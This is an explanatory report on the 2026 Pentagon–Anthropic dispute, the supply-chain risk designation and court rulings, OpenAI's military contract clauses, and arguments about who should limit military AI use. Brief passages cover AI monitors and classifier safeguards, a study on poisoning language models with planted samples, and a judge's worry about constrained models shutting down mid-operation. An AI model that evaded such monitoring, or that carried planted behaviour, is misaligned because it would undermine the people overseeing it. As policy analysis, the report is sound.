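Michael also had a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Allowing exceptions by phone is more flexible than a flat ban, but commanders would understandably not want to depend on reaching a software company.

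### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

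Pentagon officials sent what they called their best and final offer the following night, according to a CBS News report cited by Common Dreams. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the new wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies, like the Pentagon, that depended on it. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation on X. He also banned every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

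OpenAI accepted the GenAI.mil terms more than two weeks before Hegseth threatened Anthropic, so the threat probably does not explain why OpenAI agreed. The threat would matter more if OpenAI later wanted to restore a restriction.

### The supply-chain risk designation

Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, under two laws that allow the Pentagon to exclude suppliers who might tamper with its systems. Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that would have fallen around the start of September.

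Hegseth relied on a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor was using Claude. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, which makes software for the military, about the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use.

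On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's decision, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." This is hard to reconcile with a memo from two days earlier that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat."

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The rest of the case went to Lin in San Francisco.

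On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until a court decides the case. She found the designation before her "likely both contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). She delayed the order for seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The injunction suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the two designations, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

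The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude despite Lin's injunction.

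In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law she was applying, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She found no basis for suspecting that a company that openly argued over contract terms would do so.

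The government's technical case had also narrowed to the claim that it could not trust Anthropic with future versions of Claude. Anthropic had shown that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

Lin did not decide whether the two exceptions were wise or whether the Pentagon had to accept them. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Pentagon could legally have left Claude off GenAI.mil, and it still could even if Anthropic won every remaining appeal.

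On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the second designation. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader than Section 3252. Judge Gregory Katsas read the Act as covering the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, even with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Katsas gave little weight to Anthropic's lack of access to installed models, because the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. His majority opinion also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining military operations, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

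Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny. But the rulings conflict on why the government acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the government considered essential.

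There is evidence for both. Hegseth's ultimatum made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the clause, which supports the majority. But Michael's memo cites the company's behaviour in the press as a reason for the designation, and he kept negotiating afterwards. The contract dispute probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to drop Anthropic. It explains much less well why Hegseth tried to stop the company from doing business with any military contractor, an order that the government later admitted had no basis in the statute.

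### Claude's position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expected the court to grant the request in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), published on 20 November. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. The court does not seem to have ruled on the request since, and neither side has announced a settlement.

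Only one of the two designations is currently in effect. Claude is still not on GenAI.mil. Vincent reports that officials named it among the planned models when they launched the platform, before the dispute derailed the plan.

Two other government agencies, NASA and the National Security Agency (which is part of the Pentagon), began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk but called Mythos, which is known for its skill at cyber operations, "a separate national security moment". If the Pentagon really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its software, it would be odd to make an exception for a model this capable.

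### The terms Google and xAI accepted

Much less is public about Google and xAI, partly because neither has openly fought with the Pentagon. The main source is still Albergotti's report that both had accepted the clause and loosened their models.

The claim about the contract clause is fairly well supported. Hegseth privately told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. In May, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, were among the companies that agreed to similar wording for classified networks, which suggests they were comfortable with such terms.

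Google's own principles also posed fewer obstacles. In 2025, it had dropped a ban on using its AI for surveillance and for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, according to The Intercept.

The claim about the models comes only from Albergotti's unnamed sources. They did not say which restrictions the companies had removed, or whether the companies had retrained the models or only loosened the filters around them. The description would fit a small change, such as letting Gemini summarise an ammunition manual, as well as a drastic one. EdgeRunner tested the companies' public models, so its refusal results can't resolve this.

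OpenAI's contract amendment of 27 February, which covers classified networks, has a section called "System Oversight" whose contents are entirely blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received for Google and xAI. This could mean that the two companies asked for less oversight, but the section may also be in their equivalent contracts for classified networks, which the Pentagon had not yet released.

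### The four companies in mid-February 2026

The table shows each company's position between OpenAI's announcement and Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. A dagger (†) marks entries based on Albergotti's anonymous sources. "None known" means that no exception is publicly known, though the company may have asked for one.

| Company | Contract clause | Model guardrails | Networks | Exceptions sought |
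|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted "all lawful uses"† | Kept its standard guardrails† | Unclassified only; ChatGPT agreed for GenAI.mil but not yet live | None known for GenAI.mil |
| Google | Accepted "all lawful uses"† | Removed some restrictions† | Unclassified only; Gemini live on GenAI.mil | None known |
| xAI | Accepted "all lawful uses"† | Removed some restrictions† | Unclassified only; Grok agreed for GenAI.mil but not yet live | None known |
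| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses" without exceptions; its own usage policy still applied | Claude Gov, with a monitor that could not block requests | Classified, through other companies; not on GenAI.mil | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare |

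## Whether OpenAI's later red lines cover GenAI.mil

On 11 February OpenAI told Reuters that it would need a new or modified agreement before the Pentagon could use ChatGPT for anything beyond unclassified work. Sixteen days later it signed one for classified networks. It then published parts of the contract and a list of three uses it would not allow, though it had published no such list for GenAI.mil.

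If the later limits also apply to GenAI.mil, OpenAI regained some of the restrictions it gave up when it accepted "all lawful uses". If they don't, staff using ChatGPT on GenAI.mil face fewer written restrictions than those using it on classified networks.

### The agreement of 27 February

OpenAI reached the agreement within hours after Hegseth announced he was blacklisting Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept. The following Monday he told employees the company had been trying to calm the dispute, but the result looked "opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*.

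OpenAI listed three red lines. It would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for making high-stakes decisions automatically. Its example of the last was "social credit", a system that scores citizens on their behaviour.

OpenAI said it would enforce these limits partly by controlling how it delivers the service. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. The company would run its own "safety stack" of technical safeguards, including classifiers, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work alongside the government. OpenAI claimed this gave the deal more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

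No law requires any of this, so these are real restrictions if the contract secures them. It apparently does secure the cloud limit, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agreement allows deployment only in "cloud networks". But OpenAI went too far in arguing that the limit rules out fully autonomous weapons. As an anonymous post on Astral Codex Ten pointed out, a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, just as human pilots do. The cloud limit doesn't forbid this, though it would be impractical wherever an enemy can jam the connection.

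### The February clauses

The contract language that OpenAI published on 28 February restricts the Pentagon less than the red lines do. It begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Use must also fit "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols", but these conditions add little to what the law already requires, because the published text names no protocol and the Pentagon decides what its operations require.

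The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction covers only what another rule already forbids, which may be very little, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike.

"Independently" is another loose word. If an officer takes a few seconds to approve each target a model proposes, the Pentagon could say the model is not acting independently. In Tech Policy Press, the surveillance expert Jake Laperruque gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system whose users spent less than a minute on each target it generated. "Direct" is also debatable. OpenAI is part of a team competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken commands, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds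 Anthropic's*. Its models would translate the commands into digital instructions, which arguably just relays a human's orders.

The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under law or policy. OpenAI's red line has no such limit. If the Pentagon scored people for loyalty and no rule required a person to approve the scores, it would cross the red line without breaching the clause.

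The intelligence clause requires any handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, three other authorities and the Pentagon's own directives, all of which the Pentagon already had to follow. The contract also bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" (U.S. persons are, roughly, citizens and permanent residents). This excludes little, because almost any official programme is subject to some constraint. A final sentence forbids domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it, which adds no new restriction.

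One sentence from February requires testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023. If the Pentagon weakens the testing rules in the revision that President Trump ordered in June, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 standard still applies to its models.

OpenAI claimed that the whole contract ties the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". But in the published text, only the directive has a date that fixes which version applies. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon could probably change what the ban covers by changing its policy. The years attached to the surveillance statutes are just part of their names. A national security lawyer consulted for Astral Codex Ten was very skeptical that permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

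OpenAI's technical control could matter more than any of these clauses. If OpenAI is allowed to use its classifiers to block lawful requests that cross a red line, it can enforce the red lines as it states them; otherwise, it can use them to enforce only the law. OpenAI says it has "full control over the safety stack" but has not published a clause granting it, and the Pentagon could cite "all lawful purposes" to object to a filter it disliked.

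### The surveillance wording of 2 March

After several days of criticism, Altman asked Emil Michael to rework the contract. The main gap was that the February text protected only "private information". According to Axios, that left the Pentagon free to use location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Amodei had warned about this kind of purchase.

The new wording bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercially acquired personal information.

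This does seem to forbid something the law allows. The first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which might limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. But the reference to purchased data would then have almost no effect, and courts usually try to avoid readings that make a contract's words pointless. The new text also omits "mass", so it should cover the deliberate tracking of even one American.

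The analyst with the file of phone locations would therefore violate the red lines by matching phones inside the United States to their owners' names, because the matching is deliberate and the data is commercial.

Laperruque worries most about the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because intelligence agencies normally describe the American data in their foreign collections as incidental. He cites U.S. Special Operations Command, which bought location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military would have acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans without deliberately tracking any of them. He adds that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching it afterwards. The words "procurement or use" make it harder, though not impossible, to argue here that searching collected data isn't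 surveillance.

Altman also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. That restriction also goes beyond what the law requires. Laperruque called it meaningful, but asked whether an agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run requests for it. The contract wording that OpenAI quoted does not include the affirmation.

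It is unclear whether or when the Pentagon signed the March wording. Axios's sources said the two sides had agreed on it but had not formally signed. OpenAI wrote the same day that it had worked with the Pentagon "to add additional language to our agreement". The public procurement record, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, was last changed on 31 March, which could reflect a signed amendment or routine paperwork.

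### Compared with what Anthropic wanted

Anthropic wanted its two bans to apply even to uses the government considered legal. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* treats this as the key distinction between the companies, because OpenAI's contract permits any use allowed by existing law and Pentagon policy. This description fits the February text well but is less accurate for surveillance after 2 March.

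OpenAI's final wording on surveillance is in one respect wider than Anthropic's exception, since it doesn't depend on how many people count as "mass". But it would do little about the problem Dario Amodei had raised with Michael, that a model might gather more about Americans than its user intended, because the user wouldn't be using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance.

OpenAI got much weaker limits on weapons use than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic wanted to bar today's Claude from choosing and attacking targets without a human involved, even if Pentagon policy allowed it. OpenAI's clause no longer applies if Pentagon policy allows such attacks.

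OpenAI seems to have better means of enforcement than Anthropic had, because OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers, while Anthropic could not see the results of Claude Gov's monitor.

The differences in wording help explain why the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI in February that sounded like those it had just rejected from Anthropic. They explain less well why it accepted the March wording, which did restrict a lawful use. A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". The official was defending the department, but Michael's email to Amodei on 4 March, which said they were "very close", also suggests that disagreement over surveillance wording could have been overcome.

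### One agreement for both deployments?

The argument that the red lines cover GenAI.mil starts with the contract's history. The Intercept describes the deal of 27 February as the latest version of OpenAI's existing Pentagon agreement, the prototype contract from 2025. OpenAI had signed the previous version on 6 February, one working day before it announced GenAI.mil. In that announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was "building on" its existing work with the Pentagon, including the pilot with CDAO.

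If the 6 February version included GenAI.mil, one agreement covers both GenAI.mil and the classified deployment. The released papers document the classified deployment, but the case for including GenAI.mil rests on timing and on a phrase from OpenAI that is vague because the same sentence also names its work with DARPA.

The procurement record doesn't settle whether the red lines cover GenAI.mil. It shows only one extra dollar of potential value, which seems odd if the Pentagon had added a service for three million people. But it also shows no money for the classified deployment, which was definitely added.

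Even a single agreement could have different terms for different deployments. The published clauses restrict "the AI System". They cover ChatGPT Mil if the contract defines that term as every OpenAI model the Pentagon receives, but not if it means only the system on classified networks. The Intercept quotes no definition, and OpenAI's post doesn't include one.

Nate Evans, OpenAI's spokesperson, made the broadest statement in September, a week after ChatGPT Mil opened. He said the company's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines, and that "our signed agreement" also reflects those lines by barring the use of "OpenAI technology" for any of the three purposes. Taken literally, that includes GenAI.mil. But he was answering questions about the prototype contracts, and he didn't say which deployments the agreement's restrictions apply to.

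OpenAI's post of 28 February suggests that the red lines don't cover GenAI.mil. It described an agreement for "classified environments" and explained the red lines in terms of features of that deployment, such as cloud hosting and the involvement of cleared OpenAI engineers. GenAI.mil also runs in the cloud, but staff don't need those engineers for routine tasks such as drafting travel forms. OpenAI announced no equivalent arrangement for checking how they use ChatGPT.

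The March affirmation's exclusion of intelligence agencies is further evidence that it doesn't cover GenAI.mil. The Pentagon had promised ChatGPT on GenAI.mil to all its personnel, which would include employees of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. If the affirmation covered GenAI.mil, the Pentagon would have had to keep those employees out of ChatGPT Mil or agree to a further modification. It doesn't seem to have announced either. It may have blocked them quietly, but the simpler explanation is that the affirmation was about classified networks.

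OpenAI also has more than one Pentagon contract. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that the company has a separate deal with the command that runs the military's cyber operations. "Our agreement with the Department of War" therefore never fully described the company's obligations.

OpenAI probably regards the red lines as company policy for everything it supplies to the Pentagon, including GenAI.mil. The whole 27 February package is much less likely to apply there by contract, though the surveillance wording might if the definition of "AI System" is broad enough.

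### What it would change for GenAI.mil staff

For most work on GenAI.mil, it makes no difference whether the red lines apply. An officer drafting a notice for mortar rounds isn't close to crossing one, and neither is an officer writing fake posts for readers abroad.

The weapons red line also matters less on GenAI.mil than elsewhere. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an American official who said the platform has no API access, so other software can't send requests to its models directly. If that is right, ChatGPT Mil can't easily control a drone, although a person could copy its advice into another system.

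In the surveillance case, however, the analyst is barred from using ChatGPT Mil to turn purchased phone locations into a list of names if the March wording applies. If it doesn't, the only contract term known to apply is "all lawful uses", and the Pentagon's lawyers would probably decide whether this use is allowed.

OpenAI's red line on automated decisions could also matter, because GenAI.mil handles so much personnel work. Suppose a personnel office has ChatGPT rank 400 civilian employees and then dismisses the bottom 40 without anyone reviewing the list. This would cross the red line as announced. It would breach the published clause only if a law or policy required a human to approve the dismissals, as employment rules may well do. OpenAI's ordinary usage policy would also require human review, but it is unclear whether that rule still applies under the GenAI.mil deal.

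### The released version of 27 February

The Pentagon has released a heavily redacted copy of the 27 February version, presumably modification P00004, through The Intercept's lawsuit. It confirms that OpenAI agreed to embed engineers with the military. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run operations around the world.

The blacked-out "System Oversight" section might contain the classifier arrangements that OpenAI described, or the Pentagon's own procedures for supervising the system. It might also specify which networks the oversight covers. The text about "Mission Models" is also blacked out. In the disputed earlier version, that text mentioned minimal refusal rates.

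This version predates 2 March by three days, so it can't resolve the questions about that date. Determining whether the surveillance wording protects people from searches on GenAI.mil would require the signed March text, the definition of "AI System" and the list of deployments it covers. OpenAI could publish all three without revealing how its classifiers work.

### Later deals and policies

The eight companies in the Pentagon's May classified agreements were OpenAI, SpaceX, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The release, as reposted on Campfyre, describes deployment at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are above GenAI.mil's Level 5. It is unclear whether OpenAI signed a new agreement or the Pentagon was counting the February one again.

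By September the military was using ChatGPT in Maven, its targeting system. Michael told reporters that Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic". Vincent notes that the Pentagon's classified systems and GenAI.mil have different suppliers, deployment methods and security levels. A safeguard on one may therefore not exist on the other.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced any further change to the published contract clauses by early December, but it has changed its general policies. The November usage policy sets limits on the use of force and on mass domestic surveillance even for exempted partners, and those limits don't depend on whether a network is classified. But the GenAI.mil agreement is nine months older than the policy, and OpenAI has not said whether the Pentagon accepted the new conditions.

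## Who should set the limits: the arguments tested

People who disagree about OpenAI's deal often disagree about who should decide what the military may do with a commercial AI model. The Pentagon wants to decide for itself, and Anthropic wanted a contract that gave it a say. OpenAI puts more trust in technical safeguards, while some critics think neither the companies nor the Pentagon should decide alone. None of them has set out an argument as premises and a conclusion, so the numbered versions below are reconstructions.

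Most of these arguments are about weapons and spying. Some are weaker when the user is a contracting officer or a personnel clerk on GenAI.mil.

### The Pentagon's argument against a supplier's veto

1. Voters choose the president and Congress, who control the military and make the laws it must obey.
2. Nobody elects an AI company, and voters can't remove its executives.
3. A supplier that forbids lawful uses overrides choices that belong to elected officials.
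4. Therefore the law alone should limit how the Pentagon uses a model.

Hegseth has argued that the government, not the vendor, should decide which military uses are lawful, according to Tech Policy Press. Some of his critics largely agree. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the threats against Anthropic disproportionate in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, but writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. He asks readers who sympathise with Anthropic to imagine a different president in 2029 whose AI supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

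The argument is weakest in claiming that the law already binds the military, because the Pentagon writes some of the rules itself. ARI objects that officials can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time without a vote in Congress, in a letter to the two armed services committees titled *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues argue in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) that when the executive judges its own compliance, the line between lawful and unlawful becomes "entirely elastic and politically contingent". Secrecy adds to the problem because voters can't punish officials for a use they never hear about.

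A defender of the Pentagon could reply that companies rewrite their rules too, as OpenAI did when it deleted its ban on military use in January 2024. Congress has also made it harder for the Pentagon to change its weapons rules quietly. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that since fiscal year 2024 the department has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. A law for fiscal year 2026 also requires written, unclassified notice of every waiver. If the Pentagon has finished the revision that President Trump ordered in June, the committees should know what is in it even though the public doesn't. But these requirements cover autonomous weapons, and there seems to be no similar requirement for chatbots.

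The companies also face some accountability to their employees and customers. Tillipman recounts that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic's position, and that a boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. OpenAI then revised its surveillance clause within days. But employees and customers are a poor substitute for voters, and they could react only because OpenAI had published the clause, whereas it has published nothing comparable for GenAI.mil.

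The Pentagon's argument is strongest for ordinary office work, because detailed laws cover purchasing and employment, and a losing bidder or dismissed employee can complain to someone outside the department. The argument is much weaker for the purchased phone location data discussed earlier, where the law is unsettled.

### The argument for limits in the contract

1. Congress wrote the surveillance laws before AI made mass monitoring cheap, so some harmful uses are still lawful.
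2. The company that makes a model knows best where it fails.
3. A contract can restrict such uses now, while legislation may take years.
4. Therefore suppliers should be able to insist on limits stricter than the law.

CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, uses translation to illustrate the point about surveillance. An agency that relies on human linguists to translate intercepted conversations has to concentrate on its most valuable targets. If an AI system can handle every dialect at once, the agency no longer has to choose, and monitoring each extra person costs almost nothing. The expense of surveillance gave people some protection, and no statute replaces that protection when the expense falls. Rozenshtein agrees that "lawful" now covers far more than it used to.

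The claim about the maker's knowledge is weaker. Developers know a lot about general weaknesses. Dorsey and colleagues cite an Anthropic study showing that a small number of planted samples can corrupt a language model of any size. But the military knows more about the conditions in which it will use a system, and a software company would struggle to find out on its own how the system performs in them. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven, the targeting system, correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, and only 30% of the time in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts.

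Rozenshtein's main objection is that a supplier may refuse to sell to the military but may not control how the military uses its product. Anthropic can keep its red lines and the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, so neither side can "conscript the other".

The F-35 comparison partly supports Anthropic. An aircraft maker tells the air force how fast and how high the plane can safely fly, and nobody considers that a veto over missions. Anthropic's exception for autonomous weapons was similar, because it rested on the claim that today's models are unreliable. Its exception for mass surveillance was closer to a list of forbidden missions. The argument that the maker knows its product best therefore supports the weapons limit much more than the surveillance limit, which has to be justified by the gap in the law.

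A supporter of contractual limits can also say that a restriction the buyer has read and signed isn't steering. American procurement law doesn't rule out such restrictions. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman explains that a supplier's power to restrict use depends on how the government buys the product, the type of contract and the negotiated terms. The supporter's argument answers the objection for fixed limits, but it works less well if commanders have to phone the company for an exception during an operation, which Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed.

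The more serious practical problem is that a contract binds only the parties that signed it, and the Pentagon can find another supplier, as it did for GenAI.mil. A supplier may also be unable to withdraw its model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until a replacement was available.

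The argument from reliability is much weaker for GenAI.mil. A typical failure there is an invented source in a draft, which staff can catch by looking it up, so a supplier doesn't need to forbid drafting. The argument from outdated law is just as strong, because matching addresses to phones doesn't require a weapon, a secret network or unusual skill, so even a short clause on personal data would be more useful for GenAI.mil than one on autonomous weapons.

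### OpenAI's argument for technical safeguards

1. A written rule doesn't stop a customer who ignores it, and the supplier may never find out.
2. A technical safeguard can block a forbidden request before it does any harm.
3. A supplier that runs its model in the cloud can keep those safeguards working and update them.
4. Therefore technical safeguards protect better than contract wording.

OpenAI made this case for its classified deployment, saying it retained "full discretion" over its safeguards there. Anthropic's experience supports the complaint about written rules, because the company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov and had to trust the department to keep its word. Tillipman, who is sceptical of OpenAI's contract, accepts that the technical safeguards may be the deal's most meaningful protection, because they can stop a use as it happens.

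But people outside OpenAI and the Pentagon can't inspect the safeguards or easily notice when OpenAI loosens them. In the copy of the classified contract released to The Intercept, officials blacked out everything under the heading on OpenAI's mission models.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman telling employees that he hoped good models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Altman expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If safeguards last only while the customer tolerates them, they depend on OpenAI's models staying better than the alternatives.

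OpenAI could fairly answer that contracts are no more transparent. The GenAI.mil agreement is unpublished, and the parties could amend it without telling anyone. Anyone with access to a model can at least test it, as EdgeRunner AI did with the public versions.

Someone in government could do the same for ChatGPT Mil, and Congress has already ordered something similar. Section 1533 of the defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, which GenAI.mil easily exceeds.

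People may not learn much from that review about how OpenAI's safeguards have changed. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no minimum performance standards and that new models appear many times a year. The team has to brief Congress but, as they describe the law, it doesn't have to publish its findings. The head of CDAO, the office that launched GenAI.mil, leads the team.

OpenAI's argument loses more force than the others when applied to office work. A filter can recognise a request about explosives from its wording, but a request for a program that joins two tables of addresses looks like ordinary data work, and whether it amounts to surveillance depends on whose addresses they are and why the analyst wants them. A filter is therefore more likely to stop an ammunition officer who needs a storage manual summarised than an analyst who is identifying phone owners. According to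 CEPA, the government sees safeguards inside models as "blunt instruments" that get in the way of lawful intelligence work. On GenAI.mil, they may also miss the uses that most need checking.

### Khlaaf's argument against company rule

1. States, not companies, owe the duties that the law of war and citizens' rights impose.
2. A company that sets a military model's guardrails decides part of how a state meets those duties, whether the guardrails are strict or lax.
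3. Companies profit from selling the models and don't answer to the public.
4. Therefore companies should not set the limits.

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept she was worried that private corporations were making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". She said these decisions included setting the guardrails that constrain a military as well as recommending targets. Her argument counts against Anthropic's red lines as much as against a model that answers everything.

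It also counts against the Pentagon's practice of asking the companies for advice. According to the AI Now Institute, the prototype contracts scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which AI companies would predict the dangers of their own products. Khlaaf called this kind of self-reporting a conflict of interest and wants independent assessment instead.

A model still has to behave in some way while legislatures decide what limits to set. OpenAI makes a choice about military use whether it trains ChatGPT to refuse questions about mortars or to answer them. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" instead of choosing limits has in effect let the Pentagon choose them.

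Dorsey and colleagues take a position that Khlaaf might accept. They say a company's guardrails can't replace the legal reviews that states carry out on new weapons, but can add a layer of precaution. The treaty article they cite for those reviews does not bind the United States, which never ratified the treaty, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. They call for binding international rules and don't want the executive or the companies to be the final judge. On this view, a company's default settings are acceptable as a stopgap, as long as nobody treats them as sufficient.

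Khlaaf's argument has little bearing on most uses of GenAI.mil. No state obligation is at stake when OpenAI decides how ChatGPT fills in a travel form. The argument does matter when staff use the platform to rank employees for dismissal or to research individuals, because the government owes those people duties that it can't pass on to a software company.

### The argument from participation

1. The Pentagon will give its staff AI chatbots whether or not careful companies take part.
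2. If careful companies stay out, staff will rely on the products of less careful ones.
3. Therefore a careful company does more good by taking part.

Some OpenAI employees made a version of this argument about Grok, according to Albergotti's source on the company's discussions. They had some reason for concern. Rozenshtein quotes another writer's description of Grok's "documented history of biased, misleading, antisemitic, and harmful outputs".

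Altman's remarks about xAI suggest that the same competitor that gives a careful company a reason to work with the Pentagon also weakens its bargaining position once it does. Every company that accepts the Pentagon's terms also leaves the next one more isolated. Hegseth used this against Anthropic when he told Amodei that other vendors had not raised similar concerns. Later in February, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by asking the Pentagon to offer its classified terms to every AI company and to settle with Anthropic. A few days later, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

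The argument is weak on GenAI.mil because when one model refuses a question, users can ask another. Grok arrived on the same day as ChatGPT, and Gemini was already there. In EdgeRunner's test of public models, Grok 4 answered ten times as many of the veterans' questions as GPT-5.2. OpenAI's presence may still help staff who choose ChatGPT because they find it more accurate, but ChatGPT's restrictions limit only people who don't switch to another model.

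### Bills that would move the decision to Congress

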